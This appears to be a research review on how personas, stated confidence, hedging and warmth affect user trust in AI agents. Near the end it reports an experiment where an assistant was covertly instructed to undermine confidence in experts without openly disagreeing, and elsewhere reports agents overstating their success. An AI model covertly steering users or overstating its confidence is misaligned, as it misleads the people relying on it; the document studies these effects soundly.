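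Some recent evidence conflicts with the uncanny valley effect, at least for the kinds of faces and voices that companies now use. Alipour and colleagues cite experiments in which very humanlike voices, and realistic avatars in virtual reality, did not consistently seem eerie or reduce trust. Mirowska and Arsenyan (2025) showed people a card with a picture of a possible AI teammate and a short description of its temperament. According to *Embedding AI in the workplace* (2026), an account from Mirowska's business school, NEOMA, people found the agent less strange and were more willing to work with it when the picture was more realistic. Cartoonish agents seemed less credible at work. Perhaps avatar software is now good enough to avoid the effect, but people in this study saw only a card, so they could not notice a stiff smile or a badly timed nod.

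### Live conversations in ten countries

*Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments in which 3,500 people talked to a working chatbot. In the first, 1,100 people in ten countries chatted with OpenAI's GPT-4o in their own language for about four minutes about everyday subjects such as food. The chatbot's instructions forbade it to pretend to be human, and participants knew that it was an AI. Even so, 68 per cent rated it somewhat or completely humanlike.

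When asked directly in the questionnaire, 75 per cent of participants also rated the chatbot as conscious. But when they described in their own words what had made it seem human or not, fewer than one in 200 mentioned consciousness. They wrote about the flow of the conversation (32 per cent), whether the chatbot understood their point of view (24 per cent) and how fast it replied (22.5 per cent). The percentages for these written answers are rough, because a language model sorted them and even the human coders often disagreed with each other. Still, they suggest that how an agent converses does more to make it seem human than beliefs about its inner life do, and that a high score for "conscious" may not mean much.

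The second experiment tested whether human-likeness affects trust. It had 2,400 participants, 400 in each of six countries, and varied two sets of cues independently:

- **Design characteristics.** In the humanlike version, the chatbot had a human emoji and a local name such as Alex. It wrote informally, used emojis, and varied the speed and length of its replies. In the machinelike version, it had a robot emoji and replied quickly in a neutral, consistent style.
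- **Conversational sociability.** In the sociable version, the chatbot was warm and empathetic, asked follow-up questions and adapted to the user's style. In the other version, it was factual and kept to the task.

The researchers changed only the chatbot's instructions and presentation, though developers can also train warmth into the model itself. Participants rated how humanlike the chatbot seemed on a five-point scale. The table shows the increase in this rating over the version with neither set of cues.

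| | Factual manner | Sociable manner |
|---|---|---|
| Machinelike design | 0 (baseline) | +0.181 |
| Humanlike design | +0.204 | +0.386 |

The two effects add up (0.204 + 0.181 = 0.385), so there was no sign that a human name makes friendliness more convincing, or the reverse. The combined increase of 0.386 points is about a third of a standard deviation, which is modest for a design that used nearly every cue available in text. GPT-4o is sociable by default, so even the "machinelike" version may have seemed fairly human.

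The combined version seemed significantly more humanlike in Brazil, Germany and the United States, but not in Egypt, India or Japan, even though Schimmelpfennig and colleagues describe the increase as reliable across all the countries in the sample. In the pooled sample, the combined version seemed no more competent or intelligent than the baseline.

The most humanlike chatbot didn't earn more trust either. In a trust game, participants could send the chatbot any part of 100 points, which were worth real money. They sent almost exactly the same amount to the most and least humanlike versions. The difference was 0.002 standard deviations, and a further test ruled out an effect of 0.2 standard deviations or more in either direction. Trust ratings didn't rise significantly. People did write more messages to the friendly chatbot with a name, an increase of a quarter of a standard deviation. The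 researchers suggest that people wouldn't trust the chatbot more unless it also seemed more capable or more aligned with their goals.

#### Differences between countries

The average could hide opposite effects in different countries. Brazilian participants reported more trust in the humanlike chatbot, wrote more, and were more inclined to use it again and to see it as a friend. In Japan, the version with a humanlike design but a factual manner lowered reported trust and made people less inclined to use the chatbot again. These results seem to conflict with Gupta and Chauhan's finding that anthropomorphism correlates with trust more strongly in Eastern cultures. However, a correlation between ratings can differ from the effect of a design, and "Eastern" includes many different cultures.

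Schimmelpfennig and colleagues single out changes in trust in Brazil and Japan that were in questionnaire answers, not in the amounts people sent in the game. These changes are not evidence that a persona made Brazilians risk more money or Japanese participants risk less.

Even the differences in reported trust need confirmation. Each version had only about 100 participants per country, which is enough to detect an effect of 0.4 standard deviations but not a much smaller one. The researchers also compared three versions with the baseline on six outcomes in six countries, and about five of those 108 comparisons would look significant by chance even if the persona had no effect. They call the country results exploratory, which seems right, but their conclusion that culture determines the effects of humanlike design is too confident given these results.

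#### What the trust game could detect

The game may have hidden an effect. Participants learned that the AI was trying to maximise its own points, which gave them a good reason to send it little, whatever its name. A dislike of betrayal may also have reduced the amounts they sent. The game also measures expected fairness more than expected competence.

The result also doesn't rule out an effect of the size the correlations suggest. Suppose the correlation of about 0.3 between human-likeness and trust is entirely causal. A design that makes a chatbot seem 0.32 standard deviations more humanlike should then raise trust by 0.3 × 0.32, or about 0.1 standard deviations. With some 600 people in each group, the trust game's margin of error was about 0.11 in either direction, so an effect of 0.1 could narrowly have gone undetected. The experiment makes a large effect of text cues on trust very unlikely,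 at least in short, low-stakes conversations, but it doesn't exclude a small one, which might still add up over thousands of decisions.

### Johanna and Johan

A study with a more vivid persona did find higher trust. Researchers at the University of Limerick, the University of Zurich and SKEMA Business School published it in 2026 in the *Proceedings of the ACM on Human-Computer Interaction*. Wearing virtual-reality headsets, 189 knowledge workers brainstormed workplace problems in a virtual office with three AI assistants in turn: a text chat, a desk robot and a life-sized colleague at the next desk. The colleague was either Johan, who had a male voice and wore jeans and a T-shirt, or Johanna, who had a female voice and wore a skirt. All the assistants ran on the same OpenAI model.

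Landymore (2026) reports in *There's Even a Pay Gap Between Male and Female AI Agents* that participants trusted the humanlike assistants more than the chat or the robot and gave them more credit for the work. Participants also paid the humanlike assistants more. After each task, they divided up to four Swiss francs between themselves and the assistant, on the understanding that the assistant's share would fund its development.

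Several differences could explain why Johanna and Johan gained trust when the chatbot Alex did not. They had a body, a face and a voice, while Alex had an emoji. Their users had a work task rather than small talk. Those users also met several assistants in a row, which makes the differences more obvious and may have hinted at what the researchers were looking for, whereas each of Alex's users met only one version. Most offices have no identical but faceless assistant to compare with, so the study of Johanna and Johan may overstate how much a persona would matter there.

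The payments show that appearance can affect behaviour as well as questionnaire answers, but they don't measure reliance. People decided how to divide the money after the work was over, and someone could reward Johan generously without having used any of its ideas. Brainstorming also lacks the right and wrong answers needed to detect over-reliance.

An earlier interview study with the same avatars is more relevant to delegation. As Cambridge Judge Business School describes in *Humanlike AI in the workplace* (2025), white-collar workers in Switzerland turned to face Johanna or Johan, greeted them and said "please" and "thank you", but tended to give the desk robot blunt commands while looking at the screen. One worker gave the robot short, precise instructions because it looked like a machine, but talked to Johanna like a colleague who could be expected to work out what was meant. If many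 people do this, a humanlike persona could lead them to give vaguer instructions when they delegate tasks, even if they trust the agent no more than before. The agent could then guess wrongly and make mistakes that more precise instructions would have prevented.

The same persona can disappoint. Some of those workers found the avatars unsettling, and others were frustrated when the agent wasn't as fast or accurate as its appearance suggested. Johanna took two or three seconds to answer, according to *AI Needs to Become More Human*, Gull's article on the Zurich laboratory that works with the two avatars. That pause is normal for software but would seem strange from a human colleague.

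### Gendered agents

In *Identical AI assistants, unequal pay*, Kitson (2026) reports that participants paid an AI assistant called Johan 2.96 francs on average and one called Johanna 2.54. The gap is about 14 per cent of Johan's pay. The researchers put it at 10.25 per cent, apparently as a share of the four francs available. Both men and women paid Johanna less, yet 30 of the 34 participants the researchers interviewed said an assistant's gender made no difference to how they trusted or rewarded it.

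Trust did not explain why participants paid Johanna, the female avatar, less than Johan, the male one. The researchers found no significant difference in trust or credit between the two, according to *Female AI agents would get paid less than male ones, study finds* (Tilo, 2026). A trust survey alone would therefore have suggested that gender didn't matter. But participants saw Johanna as less humanlike than Johan, although the avatars had scored about the same in a pilot study. The researchers can't say whether people paid Johanna less because it appeared female or because it seemed less human. Because the study used only one avatar of each gender, clothes or voice quality could also be responsible.

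Other experiments give conflicting results about which gender has the advantage. *Robot's Gendering Trouble (2022)*, a review of research on humanoid robots, includes one experiment in which a male robot seemed more humanlike than a female one and another in which it seemed less so. In a third, people donated more to the female robot, the opposite of what happened to Johanna. A fourth found that a robot's gender had no effect on trust. Kitson also mentions research from Dublin and Munich that used the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each side can cooperate or take advantage of the other. Players exploited AI partners labelled female more than others. On this evidence, a company would be wrong to expect either a male or a female persona to win more trust in general.

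Mirowska and Arsenyan suggest that the results are inconsistent because people judge whether an agent fits the job. Participants were less accepting of a male agent with a warm temperament in logistics, but viewed the same agent very positively in a workplace with a strong social side. According to NEOMA, people are generally more likely to reject an agent if its gender, manner and work don't match their stereotypes. Participants judged the agent without seeing it do anything, so their judgements could hardly reflect how well it worked. A persona that follows stereotypes may make people more willing to accept an agent at first, but it also reinforces those stereotypes and doesn't help users spot mistakes.

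### Perceived risk

A persona might make an agent seem safer and so lead people to check its work less. *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (Reani, He and Bao, 2026) studied perceived risk among 1,256 people who used an AI system for financial advice. The researchers tested several designs of the system, some more humanlike than others, and asked participants how risky it would be to follow its recommendation.

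The study distinguished cognitive trust, the judgement that an adviser is able and reliable, from affective trust, the feeling that it cares. People who saw the adviser as more humanlike had more of both, and so saw less risk in following its advice. But among people who knew a lot about finance, greater human-likeness went with a higher sense of risk, while among those who knew little, it went with more cognitive trust and so a lower sense of risk. An expert may find a chatty adviser unprofessional, while a beginner, who has few other ways to judge the advice, finds the same manner reassuring.

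If this is right, a humanlike persona reassures the people least able to catch a bad recommendation. However, Reani and colleagues analyzed how humanlike each participant found the adviser, not which design the participant saw. This was sensible, since two people can disagree about how humanlike the same avatar is. But it means the link from human-likeness to trust and perceived risk is again a correlation between questionnaire answers. A lower sense of risk is also not necessarily a mistake, since someone who overestimates the danger of good advice would be better off trusting it a little more.

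Voice assistants show a similar pattern. *Humanlike design of AI voice assistants helps users disregard security risks* (University of Kansas, 2026) describes a survey of 277 users by Andrew Chen and colleagues. Users who found the assistant more humanlike enjoyed it more, and those who enjoyed it more saw less security risk and were less inclined to stop using it. After accounting for enjoyment, human-likeness had little direct connection with perceived risk. The survey can't show whether enjoyment or lower perceived risk came first, since people who worry about security may enjoy the assistant less. It also doesn't show that anyone took fewer precautions.

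Earlier findings on perceived risk are mixed. Reani and colleagues cite an experiment with gambling machines in which humanlike eyes made people who felt powerless see more risk and people who felt powerful see less. In a banking study, perceived risk rose at some points and fell at others as the agent looked more human, a pattern consistent with an uncanny valley.

### Three claims about humanlike cues

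The evidence is very different for three claims about humanlike cues: that they make an agent seem more human, that they make people say they trust it more, and that they make people accept its mistakes. People who warn about humanlike agents and people who sell them often conflate these claims.

Experiments provide good evidence that humanlike cues affect how human an agent seems, although in text the effect is modest and may not appear in every country. Designers also have less control over this effect than they might think, as the unexpected difference between Johanna and Johan shows.

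The evidence on reported trust is positive but uneven. The correlations are consistent, but they exaggerate the effect of design to the extent that questionnaires overlap and satisfied users rate everything highly. The experiments that found an effect gave the machine a voice, and in the virtual office also a body, while those that changed only text found little or no effect. Voices and bodies may matter more than names and emojis. But the studies of Iris and Johanna were also much smaller than the chatbot experiment, and small studies tend to be published when they find an effect. Separating the two explanations would take a large experiment that gives the same agent a voice for some users and only text for others.

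There is very little direct evidence that humanlike cues make people rely on wrong output. Iris drove without error, Johanna's ideas couldn't be marked right or wrong, and the trust game had no task at which the chatbot could fail. The most relevant result is evidence against the claim. Kulms and Kopp (2019), whose experiment Alipour and colleagues describe, found that people reported more trust in a more humanlike agent, but that how far they trusted its advice in practice depended on the quality of the advice, not the agent's appearance. This was only one experiment, and people could judge the advice for themselves. Appearance might matter more when people can't judge quality, as with the financial beginners.

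An adequate test would not be especially difficult. In the datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed, people adopted about 20 per cent of the wrong advice they received. If a persona like Maya's raised this to 24 per cent, a fifth more errors would get through. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that change, researchers would need about 1,700 decisions on wrong advice under each persona. If each participant saw ten planted errors, each group would need 170 people, or somewhat more because one person's decisions tend to resemble each other. The chatbot experiment had about 600 participants in each group.

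## How do users respond when an agent states its confidence?

An agent's stated confidence, unlike its portrait, can help users find errors. How much it helps depends on how often the agent is right, how confident it says it is, and how confident the user becomes. Suppose five agents each judge 70 per cent of a set of difficult expense claims correctly.

| Agent | Right | Average stated confidence | Average user confidence | Stated minus right | User minus stated | User minus right |
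|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate about itself and believed | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Overconfident and believed | 70% | 90% | 90% | +20 | 0 | +20 |
| Accurate about itself, but the user adds confidence | 70% | 70% | 90% | 0 | +20 | +20 |
| Overconfident, but the user discounts it | 70% | 90% | 70% | +20 | −20 | 0 |
| Underconfident and believed | 70% | 50% | 50% | −20 | 0 | −20 |

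Users overtrust the agents in the second and third rows equally, but the remedies differ. The agent in the second row is overconfident and needs better estimates. The agent in the third row already gives good estimates, but something else, such as a long answer or a cheerful greeting, makes users surer than the estimates warrant. In the fourth row, the agent's overconfidence and users' discounting cancel out, but only while users keep discounting. A new employee who doesn't know to discount would trust the agent too much, and an experienced one would trust it too little if its developers corrected the estimates.

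Even perfectly calibrated confidence doesn't help users find mistakes if it is 70 per cent for every claim. Researchers measure how well confidence separates right outputs from wrong ones with the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right output has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and an AUC of 1 means that every right output has higher confidence than every wrong one.

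### Overconfident and underconfident advisers

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, varied an AI adviser's stated confidence while keeping its accuracy at 70 per cent. Their 126 participants judged whether photographs came from New York, Chicago or San Francisco, a task on which people working alone scored about 65 per cent. Participants gave a first answer, saw the AI's answer with its confidence shown as a percentage and a coloured bar, and could then change their own.

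| Average stated confidence | Rate of adopting the AI's advice | Gain in accuracy after seeing the advice |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 6.5 points |
| 70% | 57% | 11.9 points |
| 80% | 70% | 7.2 points |

Participants lost about two fifths of the benefit of the advice when the AI's stated confidence was ten points too high or too low. The overconfident AI led them to accept more wrong answers, and the underconfident one led them to reject more right ones. Only 26 per cent of those with the overconfident AI recognised that it was overconfident, and most thought its confidence was about right. The group's trust ratings didn't differ reliably from those of the other groups.

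In a second experiment, Li, Yang and colleagues told another 126 people in advance whether their AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated, and gave them feedback on ten practice questions. About three quarters of those with a miscalibrated AI now recognised the problem. People with the overconfident AI accepted fewer wrong answers than before, but they also rejected more right ones. Their accuracy rose by 8.0 points, which was not reliably better than the earlier gain of 7.2. They also trusted the AI's accuracy less, although it hadn't changed.

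The warning may partly explain this result. Its example was an AI that states 90 per cent confidence but is right 70 per cent of the time, which is twice the actual gap. Anyone who took the example literally would have discounted the scores too heavily. Users who know that an agent overstates its confidence also need to know by how much.

### What users infer from the text of an answer

Chatbots often give an answer and an explanation without a percentage for their confidence, so users have to judge from the text how reliable the answer is. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared these judgements with the model's internal confidence. A language model assigns probabilities to possible continuations of a text, so researchers can calculate the probability it gives its chosen answer. In the first set of experiments, participants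 read a question with the model's answer and its ordinary explanation, and estimated the chance that the answer was right.

The models' internal probabilities separated right from wrong answers fairly well, with AUCs of about 0.75 to 0.78, while the readers' estimates had AUCs of only 0.59 to 0.60. The models' output therefore left out useful information that the researchers could recover from the probabilities. On multiple-choice questions, readers also thought the models were right much more often than they were. The models, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, are all old now, so their calibration is weak evidence about current systems. The way people read explanations has probably changed less.

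In a second set of experiments, Steyvers and colleagues had the models write that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", in a long explanation, a short one, or a bare statement with no explanation. Readers were more confident in an answer when the model said it was surer, and also when its explanation was longer. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34, but the extra words didn't help readers tell right answers from wrong ones. The AUC for this was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with bare statements.

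Steyvers and colleagues suggest that people read shallowly and took length as a sign of accuracy. If so, a talkative persona, like the agent in the third row of the first table, may gain trust without claiming to be sure. This could matter for delegated work, because an agent that has spent an hour on a task can easily produce a long report. However, the experiments used trivia and exam questions, and a long report may contain details that a knowledgeable user can check.

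The researchers then looked only at cases where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, such as "not sure" on a low-probability answer. In these cases, readers' estimates were closer to the truth and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. This was a simulation using existing responses, so no participant used a system whose wording was consistently informative. People might do even better with such a system once they learned that its wording was reliable.

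But the matched wording didn't make participants' final answers more accurate. They knew too little about the multiple-choice subjects to improve on the model. When they overrode it, they were right 33 per cent of the time, while the model was right on 39 per cent of the same questions. A warning is useful only if the user can do something better than accept the answer, such as look it up or ask a colleague.

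### "I'm not sure" and "It's not clear"

*I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 404 participants answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and could search the internet. One group had no AI. The other three saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on four of the eight questions. For one of these groups, half of the answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". For another, half began with an impersonal hedge such as "It's not clear, but it seems". The last group saw no hedges.

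| | No AI | AI without hedges | AI with impersonal hedges | AI with first-person hedges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer agreed with the AI's | 58.4% | 80.9% | 77.6% | 74.8% |
| Final answer correct | 74.2% | 63.9% | 67.9% | 72.8% |
| Correct when the AI was right | 77.9% | 88.5% | 88.7% | 90.2% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 64.7% | 33.0% | 40.1% | 47.8% |

First-person hedges lowered agreement with the AI and raised accuracy, and both changes were statistically significant. Almost all of the improvement came from questions the AI got wrong. On those questions, people gave the AI's wrong answer 67 per cent of the time without hedges and 52 per cent of the time with first-person hedges. People who had no AI gave the same wrong answer 35 per cent of the time, so the hedges removed a little under half of the extra errors the AI had caused.

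Impersonal hedges, such as "It's not clear", had smaller effects in the same direction, which could be due to chance. The experiment supports using first-person hedges, such as "I'm not sure", but it doesn't establish that they work better than impersonal ones, because agreement did not differ significantly between the two.

The two wordings may work in different ways. Impersonal hedges mainly affected how people treated the answers that contained them. First-person hedges seem to have made people more cautious about the AI's other answers as well. When the AI was wrong and did not hedge, the first-person group answered correctly 44 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for the impersonal group. People's explanations fit this pattern, as about 21 per cent of the first-person group attributed the hedges to the AI's limitations, compared with 7 per cent of the impersonal group, who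 more often blamed hard questions or conflicting sources. The first-person group was also less inclined to use the system in future. These comparisons are mostly exploratory, so another experiment would have to confirm them.

Saying "I'm not sure" did not make the AI seem more like a person. Ratings of humanlikeness were almost the same in all three groups, at 3.0 to 3.1 on a five-point scale.

### Words, scores and highlighting

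A developer can also show confidence as a number or a picture. Kim and colleagues note that people often prefer words and find them more intuitive. They add that numbers and charts are more precise, but that even experts misread them. Experiments with numbers give mixed results. In the city-photo task, changing the average stated confidence by ten points changed how often people took advice. In a test with medical questions, a confidence score had no clear effect.

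In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight medical questions with AI answers, half of them wrong. Participants who saw a bar showing the AI's uncertainty about the whole answer agreed with the AI 66 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for those who saw no uncertainty information. The first group answered 62 per cent of questions correctly and the second 66 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance.

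The scores came from the model itself, and the researchers deliberately didn't select answers with good estimates, since current methods often assign high confidence to wrong answers. People might have ignored the bar, or used it and gained nothing because it wasn't informative enough. Neither explanation would show that words are better than numbers. A fair comparison would present the same estimates in both forms, which neither this experiment nor Kim's did.

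More detailed displays made some users less careful. One group saw each word shaded by how uncertain the model was about it, and agreed with the AI 73 per cent of the time. Another group saw a diagram of the argument with a score for each step. They opened the AI's links on 32 per cent of questions, compared with 56 per cent for people who saw no uncertainty information. They also searched the web less, and their answers were no more accurate. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram let people judge reliability without looking elsewhere. If so, people were relying on the AI's account of its own reasoning instead of checking independently.

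### How context changes the same phrase

A reader may take "I'm pretty sure" as a boast from one agent and an admission of doubt from another. In *REL-A.I.*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) measured such differences with a trivia game. Participants saw a question and only the opening of an AI agent's answer, such as "I'm certain it's...", then chose to rely on the agent or look the answer up later. They gained points for relying on a right answer, lost points for relying on a wrong one, and scored nothing for choosing to look it up. The score didn't affect their pay.

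Each of the three experiments had 50 participants, who played with several agents in turn. In the first, one agent used certain and moderately confident phrases, while the other used moderately confident and doubtful ones. Participants relied on the moderate phrases about five percentage points more often when they came from the doubtful agent, and for "I'm pretty sure it's" the difference reached 20 per cent. A moderate phrase seems stronger beside "it could be" than beside "undoubtedly". Participants still rated the doubtful agent as less competent, and 40 per cent were willing to work with it again, compared with 74 per cent for the confident one.

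Calibrating an agent phrase by phrase is complicated because users may interpret a phrase differently depending on how the agent usually writes. If two agents are each right 75 per cent of the time when they write "pretty sure", users may still rely on those answers more from one agent than from the other. An employee who moves from a blunt agent to a hesitant one would have to learn what the new agent's phrases mean.

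In the second experiment, the agents used the same range of confidence phrases but had different personas. "Agent37821" and "Gordon" had only names, while "Marvin" also began half of its answers with "I'm happy to help!". Using a human name instead of a number made little difference. People relied on moderately confident phrases about ten points more often when they followed Marvin's greeting than when they came from Agent37821. The greeting contained no information about the answer, so this added reliance widened the gap between the agent's stated confidence and the user's.

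The third experiment varied the subject matter. People relied on moderately confident phrases 58 to 60 per cent of the time for mathematics and abstract algebra, and 50 to 53 per cent for philosophy, world religion and law. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues suggest that people still think of computers as good at calculation. That could be a sensible guess about some systems. The experiment can't show whether it was a mistake, because it measured how often people relied on the agent, not whether they were right to.

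The game probably exaggerates all three effects. Participants never saw the agent's answer, so they could rely only on the question, the wording and the persona. Someone who can see that an agent has named the wrong capital won't be swayed much by a friendly greeting. The effects should be closer to those in the game when users can't judge the answer, which is also when they most need good information about the agent's confidence.

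### When hedging fails

A hedge can do harm if it is unrelated to accuracy. Kim and colleagues assigned hedges to answers at random, and people became more cautious about right and wrong answers alike. In the impersonal group, a hedge raised the share of correct final answers from 33 to 48 per cent when the AI was wrong, but lowered it from 95 to 83 per cent when the AI was right. The overall share rose slightly because the AI was wrong half the time, so almost any reason to doubt it helped.

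The same hedging would do harm if the AI were more accurate. If people reacted the same way to an AI that was right 95 per cent of the time, they would answer about 92 per cent of questions correctly without a hedge (0.95 × 94.8 + 0.05 × 32.8) and 81 per cent with one (0.95 × 83.1 + 0.05 × 48.0). On these figures, a random impersonal hedge helps only if the AI is right less than about 57 per cent of the time. For first-person hedges, which had a smaller effect on right answers, the threshold is about 70 per cent. People might take hedges less seriously from an AI that is nearly always right, but then the hedges would also do little good. Finding that hedges help with an unreliable AI is therefore poor evidence for adding them to a reliable one.

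Another common worry is that users stop noticing a hedge that appears on every answer. Villavicencio and colleagues point out that people often accept wrong answers uncritically, even though the major chatbots all warn of possible mistakes. This is consistent with the worry, but doesn't show what people would do without the warnings. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) tested a constant disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, and advice that gave guidance without the answer. The 400 participants answered two law-school logic questions and estimated the number of beans or sweets in two jars, before and after seeing the AI's advice.

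Although the disclaimer was the same on every answer, it was the only one of the three designs that improved appropriate reliance, and it did so only on the logic questions. In general, the designs reduced over-reliance but also reduced useful reliance. A constant disclaimer doesn't identify which answers are wrong, but it can remind users to think, which is more likely to help with a logic question than with estimating the number of beans in a jar. The experiment shows that constant hedges can work at first, but four questions were too few for users to grow tired of the disclaimer, so it is unclear whether such hedges keep working after hundreds of answers.

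The opposite failure is an agent that is confidently wrong. Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) studied its effects with a betting game in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*. Participants saw 60 questions about invented facts, each with an AI's answer and stated confidence. They judged whether the answer was right, bet up to ten cents on their judgement, and then learned the result. For some participants, the AI's confidence was a good guide throughout. For others, the AI answered questions 11 to 15 wrongly with a stated confidence of 70 to 100 per cent.

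After those five errors, participants bet about 5 cents a question, compared with 7 in the group that had seen none. They were also worse at judging when the AI was right (78 per cent correct, compared with 89 per cent), and earned 4.0 cents a question instead of 5.2. Participants were betting on their own judgement, so they may have bet less because they were unsure how to read the AI's scores, not because they expected it to be wrong. Another group saw five right answers given with very low confidence. Their bets fell less, but they earned only 4.2 cents a question, so underconfidence reduced earnings nearly as much as the five errors did.

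Dhuliawala and colleagues tested how the number of confident errors affects users' trust, measured by their later bets. One confident error lowered bets by about half a cent, which could be chance. Three lowered them by 0.8 cents and five by 1.4, both statistically significant. The experiment may have been too small to detect the effect of one error, and an error that ruined someone's holiday might reduce trust more than one that lost them ten cents. Participants also learned of every error immediately, whereas users of a real agent may not discover a confident error for weeks, and it can't reduce their trust until they do.

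### How well agents predict their own success

Researchers began measuring chatbots' confidence on single questions before they began measuring agents' confidence on long tasks. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026), from Salesforce AI Research, explains why the two problems differ. On a long task, errors can build up from one step to the next, websites and other tools add their own uncertainty, and it is often hard to see where a run went wrong.

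*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 100 programming tasks that required changes to real software. One agent wrote a solution. A second agent, running on the same model, then read the code and estimated the chance that the solution would work, without being able to run any tests.

| Model | Actual success | Average predicted success | AUC |
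|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.55 |

The estimates were far too high and barely distinguished good solutions from bad ones. Kaddour and colleagues adjusted GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates statistically until they were almost perfectly calibrated. But with an AUC of 0.58, the corrected estimates have to stay fairly close to 35 per cent for most tasks. They would stop a user from expecting too much, but would do little to help the user decide which solution to check first.

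Telling the reviewing agent to look for bugs before giving an estimate worked somewhat better, reducing overconfidence by up to 15 points. GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates fell by about the same amount for working and failing solutions, so they were no better at distinguishing the two. The other two models' estimates fell further for failing solutions, though this difference could be due to chance. Newer models have since replaced all three, and their results may be better or worse.

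*Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports more encouraging results. It tested five models with downloadable weights, including Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2, on hard research questions that often took dozens of web searches. Each agent gave a confidence score at every step. The final scores were again much too high, averaging 65 per cent although the agents succeeded on only 31 per cent of runs. But the scores were usually higher for successful runs than for failed ones, with an average AUC of 0.85.

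It isn't clear why these agents did so much better than the reviewers in the programming study. Part of the reason may be that code can look right and still fail, whereas a web page can confirm an answer. But Li, Yu and colleagues also tested three of their models on command-line tasks and found final AUCs of 0.79 to 0.87. In those tasks the agents could run commands and see the results, while the reviewers could only read. An estimate may be more informative when the agent has tested its work, although the models and tasks also differed.

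Confidence scores that are too high are still useful if higher scores generally go to outputs that are more likely to be right. A company could record how often outputs at each level of stated confidence are right, and use that record to correct new scores. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) tested three ways of asking agents for their confidence, and all three produced scores above the actual success rate. It recommends using such scores for ranking, and treating them as probabilities only after a correction of this kind.

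An employee who takes the raw scores literally would trust many runs that failed. Li, Yu and colleagues flagged every run that ended with a confidence below 90 per cent. This caught 76 per cent of the failures, and 88 per cent of the flagged runs had failed. About 62 per cent of all runs failed, so these averages imply that roughly a third of the runs with a stated confidence of 90 per cent or more failed too.

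*Uncertainty Decomposition* suggests that agents are overconfident because, once committed to an action, they tend to justify it instead of criticising it. Steyvers and colleagues offer a similar explanation for chatbots, and add that developers train models on people's preferences, which favour long and detailed explanations. Training can also reward models for accurate confidence, but *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) notes that earlier work of this kind dealt with single outputs, not with whether an agent would complete a long task. The Salesforce method estimates confidence from signals across the whole run without changing the agent. On eight benchmarks, this improved calibration and better distinguished successful runs from failed ones.

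Users may also want to know partway through a task whether to step in. Halfway through the research tasks, agents were on average 77 per cent confident, and none of the measures that Li, Yu and colleagues tried had an average AUC above 0.60. Agents often switched to a different line of search, so a halfway score might refer to a plan that the agent would soon drop. Halfway scores were more informative in the command-line tasks, with AUCs of 0.66 to 0.78, perhaps because earlier commands had already changed files and the agent was less free to start again. For web research, a user deciding whether to interrupt would do better to look at what the agent has found than to ask how sure it is.

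## Do warmth and personal tailoring make users rely more?

So far every employee has met the same Maya, but an agent can also adapt to each user. It might explain a rejected claim to a football coach by comparing it to the offside rule, or give short answers to someone who asks short questions. People call many such features personalization, but at least four different things go by that name:

- The agent explains things in terms of the user's job, studies or hobbies, which researchers call contextualization.
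- The agent matches the user's personality or way of speaking.
- The agent remembers the user from earlier conversations.
- The user configures the agent, for example by making it blunter or more cheerful.

Warmth and personalization are different, because an agent can be equally warm to everyone. But people who think a chatbot has adapted to them also tend to find it warm, so an experiment on either has to vary the two separately.

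### An assistant that argued against the experts

In the experiment in *Personalized to Persuade*, 407 people in the United Kingdom read about an invented city, Harborview, that was planning a flood barrier. A group of experts had assessed the project's risks and recommended setting money aside for them, which would leave less for other public services. Participants decided whether to approve this budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. They then asked an AI assistant a set of questions, after which they made the decision and rated their confidence again.

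The assistant, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, had instructions to argue that the experts had exaggerated the risks, but not to disagree with them openly or recommend a decision. Its four versions all gave the same counterarguments. The neutral version answered in one sentence, explained the answer in three bullet points, and ended by encouraging the participant to look at the budget again. The warm version also praised the question and used emojis. The tailored version said it would explain things "based on your background" and drew analogies from the participant's work, studies or hobbies. The fourth version was both warm and tailored. Participants rated the warm versions 5.4 out of 7 for warmth and the others 4.5.

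| Assistant | Average fall in confidence in the experts | Switched from approving the budget to rejecting it |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral, not tailored | 11.5 points | 60% (41 of 68) |
| Neutral, tailored | 4.4 points | 54% (39 of 72) |
| Warm, not tailored | 4.0 points | 58% (42 of 73) |
| Warm, tailored | 8.2 points | 56% (44 of 78) |

The plain assistant reduced confidence in the experts the most. After adjustment for participants' characteristics, warmth alone made the assistant 7.7 points less persuasive (95 per cent confidence interval 1.1 to 14.3), and tailoring alone made it 7.6 points less persuasive (1.0 to 14.2). The assistant that was both warm and tailored was only 3.6 points less persuasive than the plain one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

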